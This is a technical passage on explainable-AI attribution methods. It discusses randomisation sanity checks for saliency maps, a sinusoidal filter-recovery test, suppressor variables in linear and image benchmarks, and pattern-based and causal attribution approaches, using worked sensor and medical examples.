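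The choice of task can also affect the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so trained and random networks may both produce maps that highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one task, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which were incomplete. In another, they paired two photographs but took the label from only one.

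Both the gradient and Guided BackProp then produced different maps for the trained and random networks. In the photograph task, both methods highlighted the picture that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld show examples instead of average similarities, but the examples are enough to disprove the idea that Guided BackProp never depends on training. The check is also less useful for choosing a method, because both methods now pass.

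### Revised versions of the check

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revisions of the randomisation test. One of them, the smooth version, averages the maps over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. This raised the SSIM of gradient methods, as expected if noise had been helping them do well on the test. But the largest difference between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise that averaging can remove explains a small part of the gap.

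The efficient version does not compare two maps directly. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained,

where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. A random network should give a less orderly map, so a positive result counts in the method's favour. By this measure Guided BackProp ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 finding. However, purely random maps did not always come last. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the efficient version scored 0.55 to 0.74 in different settings and the original check 0.52 to 0.69.

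The efficient version of the randomisation test would return exactly zero for frequency-domain IG on a pure tone. The map has only one peak, and its histogram is the same whatever the peak's height, because the histogram's range adapts to the scores.

The original check remains in use, often with precautions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as a complementary diagnostic. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the trained and random networks' maps with each other and with the input, which can reveal whether two IG maps agree only because both resemble the input. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies the check and a completeness test to a weather model, whose IG maps became almost constant when its weights were randomised.

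### Passing one check and failing the other

The randomisation check tests only whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomised, while the sinusoidal test compares the map with a predicted number. The table shows how four methods would do on the one-layer network if the randomisation check used rank correlation.

| Method | Sinusoidal test | Randomisation check |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-domain IG | Passes | Fails on pure tones, because the peak stays in place |
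| Division by input power | Passes | Fails on every input, because the order of the scores never changes |
| SmoothGrad with very large noise | Fails, because it returns the squared gain | Passes, because its map depends on the weights |
| Random map generated from the weights | Fails | Passes |

The last method draws its scores from a random-number generator seeded with the network's weights. The same network always gets the same map, and new weights give an unrelated one, but the scores contain no information about the input or the output.

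*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of check on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activations into simpler features. On synthetic data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, autoencoders with some parts replaced by random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The test with known features revealed how much the autoencoders had missed, and the test with random values showed that a high interpretability score was not evidence of learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by randomising the language models underneath the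 autoencoders instead.

### Redrawing the filter

An experimenter can combine the two checks by randomising a filter and calculating what the new attribution curve should be. The following procedure is a sketch based on the definitions, not a published protocol:

1. Draw new weights for the filter and calculate its gain.
2. Probe the network with sinusoids that match frequency bins, and multiply the score at each probed frequency by π/a, where a is the input amplitude.
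3. Repeat this for several filters, and compare each curve with the gain of its own filter and with the gains of the others.

A method passes if each curve matches its own filter to within the sampling error and the curves differ from one another as much as the filters do. In the table, a filter with random weights 0.6 and −0.2 replaces the two-tap average. The probes have an amplitude of 1 and frequencies at which sampling errors are small.

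| Frequency | Gain of the average | Predicted score | Gain of the new filter | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 Hz | 0.970 | 0.309 | 0.434 | 0.138 |
| 4.25 Hz | 0.672 | 0.214 | 0.651 | 0.207 |
| 7.75 Hz | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.799 | 0.254 |

The probe at 4.25 Hz hardly distinguishes the filters, so one frequency is not enough. Summing the plain gradient's map over time gives about 0.5 at every frequency with the average filter and 0.2 with the new one. These sums change with the weights, so the plain gradient would pass a randomisation check, but for neither filter do they follow the gain across frequencies.

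The procedure also works on a pooled first-layer channel of a trained network if the experimenter sets any bias to zero and compares the learned filter with random replacements.

Division by input power would still pass, since it takes its total from the network's output. It would fail if the check also included a mixture of two tones. Suppose the input contains 1.25 Hz and 7.75 Hz tones of equal amplitude, and the experimenter averages the scores over random phases. IG gives 99.9% of the total to the 1.25 Hz tone with the average filter, and 86% to the 7.75 Hz tone with the new filter. Division by input power gives each tone half with either filter. Complete methods can legitimately divide a mixture in different proportions, so this part of the check should require only that the larger score move to the tone that the new filter passes more strongly.

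## Does recovering the filter show which frequencies matter in the data?

People use attribution maps to describe a model, by finding which parts of the input change its output. They also use them to learn about the data, by finding which parts of the input carry information about the target, the quantity the model has to predict. The sinusoidal test serves the first purpose, since it uses no recordings or labels.

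An attribution map that matches the filter would also show which frequencies matter in the data if models responded only to informative features. But even the best possible linear model often also responds to uninformative ones.

### Weights that follow the noise

Kindermans and colleagues show this with two inputs. The first is the target y plus random noise ε, and the second is the noise alone:

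x = (1, 0) y + (1, 1) ε.

The first term, y(1, 0), is called the signal, and the second, a multiple of (1, 1), is called the distractor. A linear model w·x returns exactly y if w·(1, 0) = 1 and w·(1, 1) = 0. Only w = (1, −1) satisfies both equations, so the model gives weights of equal magnitude to the first input, which contains y, and the second, which contains only the distractor.

The distractor determines the direction of these weights. If the distractor were twice as strong in the second input, its direction would be (1, 2) and the weights would have to change to (1, −½), even though the signal is unchanged. If the signal's direction changed from (1, 0) to (1, ½) instead, the weights would double in length to (2, −2) but keep the same direction. The weights therefore describe how to extract the signal rather than which inputs contain it.

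Kindermans and colleagues call the signal's direction, here (1, 0), the pattern. An analyst can estimate it from data by dividing each input's covariance with the output by the output's variance. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every input, the model can't use one input to cancel the noise in another, so its weights point along the pattern.

They also examined VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, to see which case is more realistic. For each neuron, they removed an estimate of the signal from the input and measured how well the remainder predicted the neuron's output. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights were little better than random directions, while estimates learned from data were much better. The weights did better in the first layer, where the filters resemble the patterns more closely. The sinusoidal test examines this layer, so the mismatch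 between filters and patterns may be smaller in that test, at least for photographs.

### Hum on two sensors

The same problem arises with frequencies, as an example worked from the definitions shows. Sensor 1 records a signal s plus 50 Hz hum h from the mains, and sensor 2 records only the hum. The strength of the hum is unrelated to the signal. The best linear model subtracts one sensor from the other:

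x₁ − x₂ = (s + h) − h = s.

Suppose a ReLU and average pooling follow the subtraction, and the experimenter probes sensor 2 with a 50 Hz sinusoid of amplitude a while sensor 1 is held at zero. The subtraction inverts the wave without changing its amplitude, so the output is a/π. Frequency-domain IG assigns all of this output to 50 Hz on sensor 2, which gives an estimated gain of 1. This estimate is correct even though sensor 2 alone contains no information about the signal.

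A feature like this is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target by itself, but it improves predictions when a model combines it with other features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A model that also receives the patient's sex as input can correct for this difference and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

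The gain at 50 Hz also depends on which sensors receive the probe.

| 50 Hz probe | Gain |
|---|---|
| Sensor 1 only | 1 |
| Sensor 2 only | 1 |
| Both sensors, same wave | 0 |

Real hum reaches both sensors, so only the last row describes what happens in use. The first two rows describe the weights correctly, but they use inputs that never occur in the data.

Attributions for real recordings can be just as confusing. Suppose the signal is a 12 Hz wave, and the model outputs one sample of the difference instead of a pooled average. At that sample the signal is 1 and the hum is 3. IG gives 1 to the 12 Hz component of sensor 1, 3 to its 50 Hz component and −3 to the 50 Hz component of sensor 2. The scores sum to the correct output of 1, but ranking them by magnitude puts the hum on both sensors above the signal.

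With the ReLU and average pooling, IG gives the hum a score of zero on both sensors. The subtraction removes the hum before the ReLU, so the ReLU's gate opens and closes with the 12 Hz wave, and the hum averages to zero over the times when the gate is open. The 50 Hz component therefore has a gain of 1 in the sinusoidal test but a score of zero on a real recording. The score would change if 50 Hz were an odd multiple of the signal's frequency, as it is for a 10 Hz signal, because the gate would then also contain a 50 Hz component.

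### Linear benchmarks

Wilming, Budding and colleagues measured how often attribution methods credit suppressors, using generated 8 × 8 pixel images. A class-dependent signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right.

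They then checked whether each method scored the signal's pixels higher than the others. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel outranks a randomly chosen other pixel, where 0.5 is chance. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records the loss of accuracy, levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The best methods approached a perfect score, and all of them use the covariance between features and outputs. They include the linear pattern and PatternNet, which extends the linear pattern to neural networks.

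Some methods, including LRP and permutation importance, assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal. PatternNet was among the methods that performed best, but its map for a single image closely matched its average map and hardly resembled the image itself, so it may reflect the dataset more than the individual prediction.

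Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduced the problem to two features and derived the scores algebraically. The first feature is the class, +1 or −1, plus noise. The second is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier has weights in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂.

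In one of their settings, c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, which gives weights of 0.703 and −0.711 after scaling to unit length. The suppressor's weight is therefore slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature. It is this large because including the suppressor raises the best achievable accuracy from 87% to 97%. The table gives the suppressor's score in this setting when the suppressor equals 1.

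| Method | Score of the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.711 |
| IG with a zero baseline, SHAP assuming independent features | −0.711 |
| Removing the feature (increase in squared error) | 0.253 |
| Permutation importance (increase in squared error) | 0.506 |
| Linear pattern | 0 |
| FIRM, which measures how the average output varies with the feature | 0 |

LIME also credits the suppressor, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that reverses a decision. Whether Shapley values do depends on how they are defined. The suppressor gets zero if they divide up the share of variance explained by a single trained model, but it gets credit if the analyst trains a new model for every subset of features. For IG, the table uses the standard result for a linear model instead of the paper's printed formula, but both formulas give the suppressor a nonzero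 score.

The two rows on removal and permutation also matter for testing attribution methods. Removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so methods that credit it score better on deletion tests. In the two-sensor model with one output sample, deleting the hum from sensor 2 changes the output by 3, while deleting the signal changes it by 1.

### Images with non-linear structure

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the benchmark to tasks that a linear model cannot solve. They trained linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks to classify images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds of 64 × 64 pixels, with 40,000 images in each dataset. In one version, they smoothed the background noise so that neighbouring pixels were correlated. Pixels outside a shape then act as suppressors because they help a network estimate the noise inside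 the shape.

They tested 16 attribution methods, and most did worse on the correlated backgrounds than on independent noise. In two of the four tasks, a simple edge detector that ignores the model outperformed nearly all of them on those backgrounds. PatternNet and the related PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes moved and rotated. Networks with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different maps, so a map that accurately describes one network may be a poor guide to the training data.

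One task shows why importance is hard to define one feature at a time. Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Each shape is bright in half the images of either class, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important, which is correct because together they determine the class. They describe this as equivalent to the earlier definition based on statistical association, but if that definition is applied to single pixels, no pixel in either shape is important.

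### What makes an explanation correct?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should define the question before designing a method to answer it. Users may want to debug a model, discover a biological mechanism or decide which treatment to change, and each purpose needs its own definition of a correct explanation. They propose that developers turn users' needs into formal requirements, then check each method by mathematical analysis and on data with known answers, and consider robustness and similar qualities last.

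The paper proposes the statistical association property as a minimum requirement for these purposes. A method has this property if every feature it gives a nonzero score is statistically associated with the target. Frequency-domain IG lacks it because it gives a nonzero score to the hum on sensor 2, which is not associated with the target. Completeness and missingness do not guarantee the property, because neither refers to a target. But the task with two shapes shows that the property is too strict if it is applied to only one feature at a time.

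A defender of model-based attribution can reply that a suppressor does change the model's output. If someone unplugs sensor 2, the hum on sensor 1 reaches the output at full strength. For an engineer who maintains the system, the gain of 1 is the right answer, because a score of zero for sensor 2 would suggest that the cable was unnecessary.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the answer depends on the application. It compares two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, while the observational version uses the correlations in the data. In a model that predicts loan defaults, replacing applicants' highest-ranked features with average values reduced the predicted risk much faster when the interventional version ranked them. In a simulation where drug response depended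 on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of the 40.

The loan experiment measures only the model's prediction. Changing an applicant's data might lower the predicted risk without making default any less likely, so the result supports the interventional version only for describing the model. The gene experiment is a better test of discovery, but its correlated features are informative ones rather than suppressors. Observational values use the correlations between features, which can reduce a suppressor's score without removing it. In the two-sensor example, if the signal and hum have normal distributions with equal variance, the interventional scores are 4 for sensor 1 and −3 for sensor 2, the suppressor, and the observational scores are 1.5 and −0.5.

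The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output is useful for debugging, and Haufe and colleagues accept several definitions of correctness. They still object to interpreting a model without knowing how its training data are distributed. This objection is justified in the two-sensor example, because the gain of 1 on sensor 2 could mean that the model detects hum or removes it.

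### Methods that use the data

Newer methods try to combine attribution with information about the data. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) adjusts the gradients in IG using the patterns. On a linear model, this multiplies each IG score by the feature's pattern. With the sensor values 4 and 3, IG gives 4 and −3. The patterns are 1 and 0, so the new scores are 4 and 0. The suppressor gets no credit, but the scores no longer add up to the output of 1, and sensor 1's score still includes the hum.

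Splitting the sensors into frequencies solves both problems in this example because the signal and the hum occupy different frequencies. The IG scores are 1 for the signal, 3 for the hum on sensor 1 and −3 for the hum on sensor 2. Multiplying them by the patterns gives 1, 0 and 0, since only the signal covaries with the output. However, the patterns come from recordings, which the sinusoidal test does not use.

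*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation to a non-linear model around one input and converts the approximation's weights into a pattern. PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods tested on the XAI-TRIS images. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whitening, which removes the correlations between features before training. This can change what the features mean. If the signal and hum have equal variance, the standard symmetric form of whitening replaces sensor 2 with (3x₂ − x₁)/√5. The new feature contains some of the signal, so a score for it no longer refers to sensor 2 alone.

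Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that an analyst needs to know causes as well as correlations. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise the reading. Because a large breakfast could also explain a high reading, ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score, as if eating them protected against diabetes.

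Their remedy calculates how much information each feature gives about the target when the other features are set from outside rather than observed. Setting the blood sugar reading breaks its link with breakfast, so carbohydrates score zero. Sensor 2 would score zero for the same reason. Unlike a test of single features, the method can also assign a nonzero score to features that matter only in combination. However, the analyst must supply the causal structure, which usually cannot be inferred from data alone.

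### From filters to hearts, brains and voices

Passing the sinusoidal test does not show which frequencies are informative, because different data can produce the same weights. Suppose two electrodes record the same 50 Hz signal with opposite signs, s/2 and −s/2, each with independent noise of equal strength. The best way to recover the signal at full size is again to subtract the second recording from the first. This gives the same weights and all the same test results as the hum example, but here the second electrode is as informative as the first.

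With a single sensor, the gain can say more about the data, provided the analyst knows how the filter came about. Suppose training finds the filter that best reconstructs a signal from a mixture with independent noise. If S and N are the powers of the signal and noise at one frequency, the expected squared error there is |1 − H|² S + |H|² N, which is smallest when

H = S/(S + N).

The gain is 0.5 at a frequency where S and N are both 1, but 0.91 where S is only 0.1 and N is 0.01. The gain therefore ranks frequencies by their ratio of signal to noise, not by how much signal they carry. A hand-built filter with the same response, like those in the published test, would give no information about any recording.

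A low gain also does not show that a frequency is uninformative. Either of the two waves in a clean pulse recording is enough to determine the heart rate, but a network might use only the slower one. Its gain at the frequency of the faster wave could then be zero.

Kechris and colleagues go further and use their maps to separate trustworthy heart-rate estimates from spurious ones. In their example of a spurious estimate, the large error supports calling it spurious. Without such evidence, a high score on a movement frequency would be ambiguous, because a network might use that frequency to recognise and discount other interference. Similarly, a speech network might respond strongly to a low frequency because it helps correct for background noise rather than distinguish words.

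Kechris and colleagues also studied a network that detects epileptic seizures from electrical recordings of the brain. They separated the recordings into statistically independent components and scored each one. Keeping only the highest-scoring component changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random component. This shows that the network depends on the highest-scoring component, but not that the component comes from a seizure. The evidence that it does is its shape, a spike-and-wave pattern that repeats about 4.5 times a second and is characteristic of epileptic activity. They warn that their maps require domain expertise and do not prove how a model behaves.

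The same ambiguity affects watermarks in photographs, which networks sometimes use as shortcuts to the right label. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark could also get a high score only because it is a suppressor, and that attribution maps alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires labelled data, which can show, for example, whether the watermark appears more often in one class. For a frequency, one would check whether its strength or phase, alone or in combination with other frequencies, varies with the target across recordings.
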